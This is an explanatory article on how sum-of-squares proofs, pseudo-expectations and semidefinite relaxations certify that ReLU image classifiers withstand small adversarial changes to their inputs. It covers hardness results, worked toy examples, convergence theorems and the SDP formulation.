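# Sum-of-squares proofs and pseudodistributions in the robustness verification of neural networks

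## What is robustness verification, and why can it not list every input?

Robustness verification means proving that a neural network keeps giving the right answer when someone changes its input slightly. The network is usually an image classifier, and researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. Verification aims to prove that no change within a given limit can cause such a failure on a given image. One family of methods, among several, uses sum-of-squares proofs, which show that a quantity can never be negative by rewriting it with squared terms, since a square is never negative. The counterpart of such a proof is a pseudodistribution, which passes a limited set of the tests that a probability distribution over attacks would pass, but may not correspond to any real attack.

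A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most of this literature deals with networks that compute the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b, and applies the ReLU function, max(x, 0), to each result, which turns negative numbers into zero. A single ReLU unit is called a neuron, and it is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Training fixes W and b before verification starts, so only the input can vary.

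An adversarial example is an allowed change of an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. The threat model specifies which changes are allowed. In the most common one, the attacker knows all the network's weights and may change every pixel by at most ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Li, Xie and Li (2020) define the same threat for other distance measures in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Researchers choose the threat model partly for convenience. It usually excludes attacks such as rotating the image by a few degrees or putting a sticker on the object, so a guarantee within the model does not cover them.

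The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class. An attack succeeds if it makes a margin negative. Verification means minimising the margin over all allowed inputs, once for each wrong class. With ten digits, that gives nine optimisation problems per image. If all nine minima are positive, no attack within the threat model succeeds. A certificate is a checkable object that proves this. It covers only one image and the allowed inputs around it, so researchers run a verifier over a test set and report the verified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.

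Testing against known attacks would take less computation, but it has a poor record. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) cites one published defence that attackers broke within five days, and seven from a single conference that were broken by one group.

### One bad input against a complete list

An attacker needs one bad input. Finding it may take effort, but checking it only requires running the network and reading the scores. A verifier has to exclude every bad input, and the simplest proof is a list of all allowed inputs with their margins, none of which is negative. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaching the same number, the perturbation size the network tolerates, from two sides. An attack that works at ε = 0.1 shows that the network tolerates less than 0.1, and a certificate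 at ε = 0.05 shows that it tolerates at least 0.05.

There are too many possible inputs to check one by one. Images in MNIST, the standard practice dataset of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if an attacker can only move each pixel a full step up or a full step down, there are 2^784 possible inputs, or about 10^236. A machine that had checked a billion billion images per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

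Even a finished list of the extreme inputs would not prove robustness, because the worst input may lie between them. For example, two ReLUs can compute |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), so a network can have the margin |x| − 0.5. On the interval from −1 to 1, this margin is 0.5 at both ends but −0.5 in the middle. Stored images have only 256 levels of grey, so a complete list of possible inputs does exist, but at ε = 0.1 each pixel has between 26 and 51 permitted values, and the list has more than 10^1100 entries.

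A verifier can group inputs by which neurons they turn on and which they leave off. The network is a linear function on each such region, so linear programming, an efficient method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints, can check a whole region at once. However, the number of patterns can reach 2^N for N neurons. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a different bound. For d input numbers and ℓ layers with at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d). With d = 784, even this bound allows far too many regions to check. The paper also proves that checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential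 time.

### What NP-completeness rules out

The hardness result that most papers cite comes from *Reluplex*, in which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one given set of linear constraints and an output for that input that meets another. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

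The argument encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with extra ReLUs that keep it close to 0 or 1. Each clause becomes a small circuit that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of its three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A last neuron adds up the clause outputs. Its value can reach the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for deciding what a network can output would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

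Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and closed them. Katz and colleagues had used the bad input itself as the short proof of a "yes" answer, without showing that it can be written in few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the neurons, because linear programming can recover an input from it. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

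Deciding whether a network has an attack is NP-complete, and an attack is itself the proof that the answer is yes. A verifier wants to prove that no attack exists. This complementary problem is coNP-complete, and it is the one that complete verification tools solve, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out. If every robust network had a short, quickly checkable proof of robustness, NP and coNP would be equal, which few experts expect. So no proof system, including sum-of-squares, is likely to have a short certificate for every robust network. In any such system, some robust networks probably have only enormous certificates or none at all.

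Several escape routes turn out to be closed as well:

- Settling for a rough answer does not help in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves this for a threat model that limits the sum of all pixel changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within a factor of about ln n of the smallest successful change, where n is the number of neurons.
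- Small networks are no refuge if they are deep. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, show NP-completeness for networks with a single input number and four neurons per layer.
- Hard cases do not depend on delicate numerical coincidences. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds a little random noise to every weight. The hardness survives, because the safe and the unsafe networks in the construction differ by a gap that grows with the number of clauses, and the noise is too weak to close it.

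None of this shows that a network trained to read digits is hard to verify. NP-completeness concerns the hardest members of a family, and the networks in these proofs are built to encode puzzles. Soltanalian explicitly draws no conclusion about typical trained networks. The experiments of Katz and colleagues also suggest that practical networks can be easier to verify than the worst case. They tested 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 patterns in theory. After their program had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined the rest. Verification was still slow. One property took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits for 41 of the networks, and the program timed out on the other four.

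Computation time depends mainly on the number of undecided neurons, those whose input can be either positive or negative within the threat model. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, and a neuron that is certain to stay on or off behaves linearly. Practical tools rely on this. An annual contest tests them on common hardware, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report its seventh edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

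### Fictitious attacks

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true property true. In practice, a complete verifier always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, is both sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but their program used rounded numbers and so lost the strict guarantee. Most fast methods give up completeness, which means they must sometimes return "unknown". Giving up soundness would defeat the purpose of a certificate, since the certified property could be false.

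Verifiers can avoid listing every input by using a relaxation, which replaces the set of real inputs and neuron values with a larger set that is easier to search. Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons z₁ = max(x, 0) and z₂ = max(−x, 0), and the margin 1.5 − z₁ − z₂. Since z₁ + z₂ = |x|, the true minimum is 0.5 and the network is robust. A crude relaxation requires only that each neuron lie between 0 and 1, ignoring that both depend on the same x. The minimum over this larger set is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, at z₁ = z₂ = 1. No input produces those values, but the relaxation provides no way to distinguish this fictitious attack from a real one.

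If the bound had been positive, the real inputs would have been safe too, because the larger set contains them. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* that a negative bound does not show whether the network is safe, since there may be a real attack or the relaxation may be loose. Li and colleagues regard the tradeoff between scalability and tightness as the main obstacle in the field. Exact methods do not scale to common network sizes, and the relaxations that do scale are typically too loose.

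Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this trade-off in general terms in a February 2018 post on worst-case guarantees. He starts from an adversary who searches for an input on which the system behaves badly. The dual of that search, meaning the optimisation problem paired with it, is an explicit list showing that the system behaves well on every input. The list is exponentially long, and the search is exponentially hard. A different proof system gives the adversary extra attacks to choose from, which makes the search easier. If the extra attacks are carefully chosen, the proof that no attack works can also be far shorter than the list.

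The attacks an adversary may use depend on the kind of proof. With proofs in first-order logic, the adversary may present any model of the axioms in which an attack exists. For certain linear programming proofs, the adversary only needs an attack on a particular extrapolation of the network. For sum-of-squares proofs, the adversary needs a pseudodistribution over attacks, which is roughly a table of averages that no test using squares can show to be fake. Christiano hoped more broadly that this view might allow a kind of verification where nobody can write a formal specification.

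This informal framing can be made precise for convex relaxations. Under mild conditions, the best bound the proof system can establish equals the margin of the worst fictitious attack. The difficulty is finding a proof system whose fictitious attacks rarely succeed.

### Semidefinite programs in outline

Sum-of-squares proofs represent fictitious attacks as matrices that must be positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if, for every list of numbers v, the sum of Mᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all rows i and columns j is at least zero. Every table of true correlations meets this condition, which limits the values the table can contain. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62.

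Finding that lowest value is a semidefinite program (SDP), which minimises or maximises a linear function of a matrix's entries, subject to linear equations and inequalities and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. Linear programming is the special case in which the matrix is diagonal. Any weighted average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, so every local optimum is also a global one. Known algorithms can approximate the best value to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, provided the solutions are not extremely large. Every SDP also has a dual, and each solution of the dual gives a proven bound on the original problem, which can serve as the certificate.

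The toy network shows the condition at work. Put the products of 1, z₁ and z₂ into a table with the rows (1, a, b), (a, c, 0) and (b, 0, d). Here a and b stand for the two neurons, and c and d for their squares. The zeros are there because the two neurons are never on together, and c + d is at most 1 because z₁² + z₂² = x². Now test the table with v = (1, −1, −1). The total is 1 − 2a − 2b + c + d, and it must not be negative, so a + b is at most (1 + c + d)/2, hence at most 1. The margin is then at least 0.5, which is the true minimum, and the fictitious attack with a = b = 1 has dropped out. Behind the test stands the square (1 − z₁ − z₂)². (A linear relaxation that ties each neuron to x would also settle so small a case.)

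Raghunathan and colleagues build the same kind of table for whole networks, with a row for every input number and every neuron. For a real input, each entry in the table is the product of two entries of a single vector. They drop that requirement, keep the linear constraints, and allow every positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies them. The resulting set still contains every real attack, but it also contains many matrices that no image produces.

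## What are sum-of-squares proofs and pseudodistributions?

Raghunathan and colleagues' table of products is the smallest member of an infinite family. Each member pairs a proof system with the fictitious attacks that the system cannot rule out. A number called the degree limits how much algebra the proofs may use. The definitions apply to polynomials in general, including those that come from neural networks.

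### Proofs made of squares

The simplest way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares. *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014), a survey of the method, starts with the inequality ab ≤ a²/2 + b²/2, which holds because a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)². Anyone can check this identity by expanding the square, no matter how it was found.

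Some polynomials are never negative but cannot be written as a sum of squares of polynomials. Hilbert proved in 1888 that such polynomials exist in several variables, though there are none in one variable. Motzkin gave the first explicit example in 1967, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y². It is never negative because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y².

Verification needs inequalities that hold only on a certain set, namely the points x with gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for some polynomials gᵢ and hⱼ(x) = 0 for some others. For a network, the inequalities include the limits on each pixel, and the equations tie each neuron to its inputs. A sum-of-squares proof that f ≥ 0 on this set is an identity

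f = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ + λ₁h₁ + … + λₗhₗ

in which every σ is a sum of squares and every λ is any polynomial at all. At a point of the set, the terms with σ are at least zero and the terms with λ vanish, so f cannot be negative there. The λs may take either sign because they only ever multiply zero. The proof has degree d if each term on the right has degree at most d, which is also how Zhao and Gan (2026), in *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin*, count it. Individual terms may have a higher degree than f, provided the high powers cancel. Raising d therefore allows more proofs of the same inequality.

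The toy network with neurons z₁ = max(x, 0) and z₂ = max(−x, 0) has a proof of degree 2. Its margin was 1.5 − z₁ − z₂, and its neurons satisfy z₁z₂ = 0 and z₁² + z₂² = x², with 1 − x² ≥ 0. To show that the margin is at least 0.5, write

1 − z₁ − z₂ = ½(1 − z₁ − z₂)² + ½(1 − x²) + ½(x² − z₁² − z₂²) − z₁z₂.

The right-hand side consists of a square, a positive multiple of an inequality, and two multiples of equations, one with a negative sign. This one line is a complete certificate for the toy network.

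Definitions differ on whether a proof may also use squares times products of inequalities, such as σg₁g₂. The University of Washington lecture notes *The sum-of-squares hierarchy and the proofs-to-algorithms paradigm* (2025) allow these terms. This gives more proofs at the same degree, but m inequalities have 2^m products. Chen (2022), in *Robustness Verification of ReLU Networks using Polynomial Optimization*, leaves the products out, as the identity above does.

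### Finding the squares by computer

Let p be a polynomial of degree 2k, and let m₁, m₂, … be the monomials of degree at most k. A Gram matrix of p is a symmetric matrix Q for which p equals the sum of Qᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ over all i and j. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix. Such a matrix can be split, using its eigenvectors, into a sum of matrices with entries of the form cᵢcⱼ, each of which contributes the square (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + …)² to p. Conversely, if p is a sum of squares, the coefficients of each square give a matrix of this form, and these matrices add up to a positive semidefinite Gram matrix of p.

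One polynomial can have many Gram matrices. For x⁴ − x² + 1, with the monomials 1, x and x², the term −x² can come from x · x, from 1 · x², or from both. If all of it comes from x · x, the matrix has −1 on its diagonal, so it is not positive semidefinite. If −2x² comes from 1 · x² and +x² from x · x, the matrix is positive semidefinite and gives the sum of squares (1 − x²)² + x².

A computer can search over all these ways of splitting the terms. The entries of Q that belong to the same monomial must add up to its coefficient in p, which is a linear equation. These equations and the requirement that Q be positive semidefinite form a semidefinite program. If there are constraints, each σ gets its own Gram matrix, and the coefficients of each λ are free variables. The bound γ can also be a variable, in which case the program maximizes γ subject to f − γ having a degree-d proof of nonnegativity.

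Chen gives an example small enough to solve by hand, the minimum of x₁x₂ on the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. At degree 2 the multiplier of the disc constraint is a constant c ≥ 0. Over the list 1, x₁, x₂, the polynomial x₁x₂ − γ − c(1 − x₁² − x₂²) has the Gram matrix with rows (−γ − c, 0, 0), (0, c, ½) and (0, ½, c). It is positive semidefinite when c ≥ ½ and γ ≤ −c. The best bound is therefore γ = −½, with the proof

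x₁x₂ + ½ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(1 − x₁² − x₂²).

This is also the true minimum, which x₁x₂ reaches at x₁ = −x₂ = 1/√2.

Ignoring numerical accuracy, Barak and Steurer say that a degree-d proof for n variables and m equations, if one exists, can be found in time m times n to a power proportional to d. This time is polynomial for any fixed degree, but the matrices grow quickly as the degree rises.

### Averages without a distribution

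A probability distribution over inputs assigns an average E[p] to every polynomial p. A pseudo-expectation of degree d, written Ẽ, imitates this for polynomials of degree at most d. It has to meet four conditions:

- It is linear, so Ẽ[ap + bq] = aẼ[p] + bẼ[q] for all numbers a and b.
- Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most d/2.
- It respects the constraints: Ẽ[p²gᵢ] ≥ 0 and Ẽ[qhⱼ] = 0 for all polynomials p and q that keep these products within degree d.

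Every real distribution on the set meets all four conditions. So does a single attack x*, with Ẽ[p] = p(x*). An operator that meets the conditions describes a pseudodistribution, but there may be no real distribution with these low-degree averages, and so no inputs to sample.

Because Ẽ is linear, its values on monomials determine all the others. The moment matrix M contains these values. Its rows and columns are indexed by the monomials of degree at most d/2, and the entry in row i and column j is Ẽ[mᵢmⱼ]. For a polynomial p = c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + …, Ẽ[p²] is the sum of cᵢcⱼMᵢⱼ over all i and j, so the condition on squares holds exactly when M is positive semidefinite. Entries for the same monomial must be equal. At degree 4, for instance, the entry in row x₁² and column x₂² must equal the entry in row x₁x₂ and column x₁x₂, because both are Ẽ[x₁²x₂²]. Each inequality gᵢ adds another matrix, with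 entries Ẽ[gᵢmⱼmₖ], which must also be positive semidefinite, and each equation adds linear equations between entries.

The toy network's table of products and the larger table of Raghunathan and colleagues are both moment matrices of degree 2. Many papers give the order instead, which is half the degree, so both matrices would be of order 1.

### Duality

Suppose that f − γ has a proof of degree d. Applying any degree-d pseudo-expectation that respects the constraints to both sides gives

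Ẽ[f] − γ = Ẽ[σ₀] + Ẽ[σ₁g₁] + … + Ẽ[λ₁h₁] + … ≥ 0,

since the definition makes every term on the right either nonnegative or zero. Hence Ẽ[f] ≥ γ for every such pseudodistribution. A real attack x* is a special case, so f(x*) ≥ γ as well. This fact is called weak duality. If f is the margin and γ is positive, no attack succeeds.

Weak duality also implies that if one degree-d pseudodistribution has Ẽ[f] = v, no degree-d proof can establish a lower bound on f above v. If a pseudodistribution gives the margin a negative average, then no degree-d certificate exists for this choice of constraints, and finding one would require a higher degree or additional constraints.

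Barak and Steurer prove a version of the claim that the best proof and the worst pseudodistribution give the same value. Their result applies to systems of equations that explicitly bound the size of the variables. For each degree d, there is either a degree-d proof that the system has no solution, which derives the false statement −1 ≥ 0, or a degree-d pseudodistribution that satisfies the system, but not both.

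The argument uses the fact that polynomials with a degree-d proof of nonnegativity form a cone, meaning that sums and positive multiples of them also have such proofs. If −1 lies outside this cone, a hyperplane separates the two. The linear function that defines the hyperplane is nonnegative on the cone, so it is nonnegative on squares and zero on multiples of the equations. Rescaled so that its value at 1 is 1, this function is a pseudo-expectation. The bound on the variables rules out the case where −1 lies on the boundary of the cone.

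A failed search for a proof therefore produces a fictitious attack that rules the proof out. *Improved Certificates for Independence Number in Semirandom Hypergraphs* (2026) states this in terms of logic, where low-degree sum-of-squares proofs are sound and complete if low-degree pseudodistributions count as models. These pseudodistributions correspond exactly to the models in Christiano's comparison with first-order logic, where the adversary may present any model of the axioms.

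### Three signs that cannot all differ

The smallest standard example of a pseudodistribution that is not an actual probability distribution has three variables. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be −1 or +1, and let s = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃. In two of the eight combinations, all the signs agree and s = 3. In the other six, two signs agree and the third differs, so s = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The true minimum of s is therefore −1.

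As polynomials, the constraints are xᵢ² − 1 = 0. At degree 2 the natural square to try is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², which equals 3 + 2s once each xᵢ² is 1. It gives the proof

s + 3/2 = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − ½(x₁² − 1) − ½(x₂² − 1) − ½(x₃² − 1),

and so s ≥ −3/2. This falls short of the truth by a half, and no other degree-2 proof does better. To see that, set Ẽ[xᵢ] = 0, Ẽ[xᵢ²] = 1 and Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ] = −½ for each pair. The moment matrix is:

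| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| x₂ | 0 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| x₃ | 0 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

For any polynomial p = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, this table gives

Ẽ[p²] = a₀² + ½(a₁ − a₂)² + ½(a₂ − a₃)² + ½(a₁ − a₃)²,

which is never negative. The table also respects the equations, because at degree 2 they can only have constant multipliers. It is a valid degree-2 pseudodistribution, and its average of s is −3/2. By weak duality, −3/2 is the best bound at this degree.

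No real distribution has these averages. If two signs have an average product of −½, they differ with probability ¾, so the expected number of differing pairs among the three would be 2¼. But at most two pairs can differ, because at least two of the three signs must be equal. Three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, do have these correlations if we replace the product of two signs with the inner product of two arrows, cos 120° = −½. The arrows satisfy the degree-2 conditions just as signs would.

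At degree 4 a proof may square s itself. Multiplying out s² produces terms such as x₁x₂ · x₂x₃, which is x₁x₃ because x₂² = 1. Altogether s² = 3 + 2s, so (1 + s)² = 4 + 4s, and therefore

1 + s = (1 + s)²/4.

The right-hand side is a square, so s ≥ −1, and this bound is exact. The simplification uses multiples of the equations, such as x₁x₃(x₂² − 1), that have degree 4 and were not available before.

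The false pseudodistribution fails at the same point. Extending it to degree 4 requires a moment matrix that includes rows for 1, x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₁x₃. The product of any two different monomials in this list reduces to one of the pairs, so this part of the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −½ in the other twelve cells. Its entries sum to 4 − 6 = −2, but this sum equals Ẽ[(1 + s)²], the average of a square, which cannot be negative.

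A person might instead prove the bound by noting that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is odd, so its square is at least 1. Low-degree sum-of-squares proofs handle such parity arguments badly. For example, an odd number n of variables, each 0 or 1, cannot add up to n/2, but Grigoriev showed that proofs of order up to n/2, rounded down, fail to establish this, as *Sum-of-squares hierarchy lower bounds for symmetric formulations* (2014) recounts. *Tight Sum-of-Squares lower bounds for binary polynomial optimization problems* (2016) proves that some quadratic problems in an odd number n of two-valued variables need order (n + 1)/2 for the exact minimum. This order corresponds to degree n + 1, which is 4 for three variables, as in the example, and 102 for 101 variables.

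For n variables that are each −1 or +1, Barak and Steurer show that degree 2n always suffices to refute an equation that has no solution. Their proof fits a polynomial through all 2^n points, and such a refutation is about as large as the list of points. At the top of the hierarchy, the algebraic proof is therefore about as long as the exhaustive check it was meant to replace.

### Putinar's theorem

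Pixel values and neurons vary continuously, so listing points can't bound the degree of a proof. A theorem that Mihai Putinar published in 1993 shows that f still has a sum-of-squares proof of some finite degree that doesn't multiply inequalities together, if two conditions hold. First, f must be strictly positive on the whole set. Second, the constraints must be Archimedean, which means that for some number N, the polynomial N − x₁² − … − xₙ² has a sum-of-squares proof from them, of any degree.

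The best provable bounds for orders 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore never get worse, and they converge to the true minimum. So in principle, every network whose margin stays strictly above zero has a certificate at some degree. This is compatible with the hardness results because the theorem doesn't limit the size of that certificate.

The Archimedean condition is slightly stronger than requiring the set to be bounded, as Zhao and Gan note, because the bound must also follow from the constraints by this kind of algebra. The condition is easy to meet in practice because limits on the pixels imply limits on every neuron. A user can therefore compute a suitable N and add the inequality N − x₁² − … − xₙ² ≥ 0 to the constraints. Chen adds a constraint of this form to obtain convergence.

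A polynomial that is nonnegative but not strictly positive on a set may have no sum-of-squares proof. For example, (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) is nonnegative on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, and zero on the edges. According to *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, 2026), it has no proof of any degree from 1 − x₁² ≥ 0 and 1 − x₂² ≥ 0 unless the proof may multiply the two constraints. Adding any ε > 0 to the polynomial makes a proof possible without multiplying them, but the required degree grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

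The bounds' rate of convergence was an open question for decades. *The Effective Lasserre's Perturbative Positivstellensatz* (2026) dates the first general estimate to 2007, when a degree exponential in a power of 1/ε was shown to be enough to come within ε of the minimum. Later work reduced this to a power of 1/ε. In October 2026 Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues settled the worst case, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. The error at order k shrinks like (log k)⁴/k² for Archimedean constraints in general, and like 1/k⁴ on a solid cube. Zhao and Gan express the general result in terms of δ, the smallest value that a suitably scaled polynomial takes on the set. With the constraints fixed, the required degree can grow like log²(2/δ)/√δ, so a polynomial whose minimum is a hundred times closer to zero can need more than ten times the degree.

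These rates do not help in choosing a degree for network verification. Their constants depend on the number of variables, the constraints and the polynomial, and therefore on the network's size and weights. The rates also hold only beyond some order k₀ that depends on the same things, so they guarantee nothing at order 1 or 2, the orders that a computer can handle for more than a few dozen variables. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues extend the faster rate of 1/k⁴ from the cube to other sets, but they assume that at every point, the constraints that hold with equality have linearly independent gradients. The usual equation for a ReLU with input y and output z is z(z − y) = 0, and its gradient vanishes at z = y = 0. A network with even one undecided neuron therefore violates this assumption, so their result does not guarantee the faster rate for it.

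How the constraints are written can matter as much as the set they describe. Suppose we want to prove that the polynomial 1 − x² is nonnegative on the interval from −1 to 1. If the constraint is 1 − x² ≥ 0, the proof is immediate. The constraint (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0 describes the same interval, but Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues report that the error at order k is then 1/(k(k − 2)) for every k ≥ 3, so the bound is still off by 1/80 at order 10.

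### From Hilbert's question to the hierarchy

In 1900 Hilbert asked whether every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares of ratios of polynomials, and in 1927 Artin proved that it is. Krivine in 1964 and Stengle in 1974 extended the result to systems of polynomial constraints, showing that every system without a solution has an algebraic refutation. These theorems show that proofs exist but don't give an efficient way to find them.

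Semidefinite programming provides a way to search for sum-of-squares proofs. Naum Shor found a form of the method in 1987, and Yurii Nesterov, Pablo Parrilo and Jean Lasserre developed others around 2000. Barak and Steurer follow Parrilo for the search for proofs and Lasserre for the dual search over moments. The sequence of semidefinite programs of increasing degree therefore has several names, including the Lasserre hierarchy, the moment-SOS hierarchy and the sum-of-squares hierarchy. Dima Grigoriev and Nicolai Vorobjov were the first to study it as a proof system, in 2001.

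The language of pseudodistributions came later, from theoretical computer science. Boaz Barak, Fernando Brandão and colleagues introduced the pseudo-expectation notation in *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications* (2012). Lasserre had worked with moment matrices, which contain the same information, but the new notation suggested a way of reasoning. One treats the pseudodistribution as a real distribution, but uses only steps that have low-degree sum-of-squares proofs. By weak duality, the conclusions then hold for the pseudodistribution. The University of Washington notes call this "Marley's principle".

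The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, has a sum-of-squares proof. It states that (f₁g₁ + … + fₙgₙ)² is at most (f₁² + … + fₙ²)(g₁² + … + gₙ²), and the difference between the two sides is half the sum of (fᵢgⱼ − fⱼgᵢ)² over all i and j. Every fictitious attack of high enough degree must therefore satisfy it. The parity argument for the three signs has no such proof at degree 2, which is why a degree-2 fictitious attack can still have the false correlations of −½.

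## How does a neural network become a sum-of-squares problem?

A sum-of-squares proof works with polynomials, and the ReLU function is not a polynomial, because its graph has a corner at zero. Polynomial constraints can still describe that graph exactly. Write y for a neuron's input and z for its output. Raghunathan and colleagues replace the statement z = max(y, 0) with three conditions:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z(z − y) = 0.

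The equation leaves two candidates, z = 0 and z = y, and the inequalities exclude the smaller one. If y = −3, the candidates are 0 and −3, and z ≥ 0 excludes −3. If y = 2, then z ≥ y excludes 0.

The threat model also becomes quadratic. A pixel x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. For a pixel of brightness 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this becomes x² ≤ x − 0.24. The linear inequalities x ≥ l and x ≤ u describe the same range, but a degree-2 proof that may not multiply inequalities together can only multiply them by constants, so it could not bound x². Without a bound on the squares, the program gives no upper bound on the neurons.

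Other papers write the ReLU differently. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) uses z(z − y) ≤ 0, which is enough because the other two conditions already make the product nonnegative. The paper shows that the resulting bound is the same. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) splits y into a positive part p and a negative part q, with y = p − q, z = p and pq = 0. For a single neuron, this gives the same table as the toy network, whose two neurons were the positive and negative parts of x.

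### The program for one hidden layer

Take a network with inputs x₁, …, x_d and one hidden layer of neurons z₁, …, zₘ. Neuron j receives yⱼ, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant bⱼ. The margin is then a linear function of the neurons, c₀ + c₁z₁ + … + cₘzₘ, where cⱼ is the weight of neuron j in the correct class's score minus its weight in the wrong class's score. Minimising this margin under the constraints above restates the verification problem exactly, so it is just as hard. The semidefinite program imposes the same constraints on pseudo-expectations only. It minimises c₀ + c₁Ẽ[z₁] + … + cₘẼ[zₘ] subject to:

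- Ẽ[zⱼ] ≥ 0 and Ẽ[zⱼ] ≥ Ẽ[yⱼ] for every neuron
- Ẽ[zⱼ²] = Ẽ[yⱼzⱼ] for every neuron
- Ẽ[xᵢ²] ≤ (lᵢ + uᵢ)Ẽ[xᵢ] − lᵢuᵢ for every input
- Ẽ[1] = 1, and the moment matrix with rows for 1, all inputs and all neurons is positive semidefinite

Since yⱼ is linear in the inputs, Ẽ[yⱼzⱼ] is the sum of WⱼᵢẼ[xᵢzⱼ] over all i, plus bⱼẼ[zⱼ]. Every constraint except the last is therefore linear in the entries of the matrix.

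Raghunathan and colleagues derive the program without pseudo-expectations. For a real input, their table of products has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, note that this rank condition is the only non-convex constraint in the formulation. Dropping the condition, a standard step called Shor's relaxation, gives the semidefinite program. For a ReLU network, this is the only step that loses information.

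The solution is a degree-2 pseudodistribution over the pixels and the neurons together, so a fictitious attack specifies values for both. For a real distribution over inputs, the ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 holds at every input, but here only the pseudo-expectation of z(z − y) has to be zero.

For the MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, the matrix has 1 + 784 + 500 = 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries. The dual is much smaller. At degree 2 the multipliers of the constraints are plain numbers, three for each neuron and one for each pixel, or 2,284 for each wrong class. To check a bound γ, one subtracts γ and the multiplied constraints from the margin and confirms that the Gram matrix of the result is positive semidefinite. Dathathri and colleagues search for these multipliers directly, and they can stop before finding the best bound because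 any feasible choice gives a valid one.

### Several layers

In a deeper network, the moment matrix has a row for every neuron in every hidden layer. The three ReLU conditions apply to each neuron, with y now a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons. The margin depends only on the last hidden layer. The deepest network Raghunathan and colleagues tested has 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, so its matrix has 1,135 rows.

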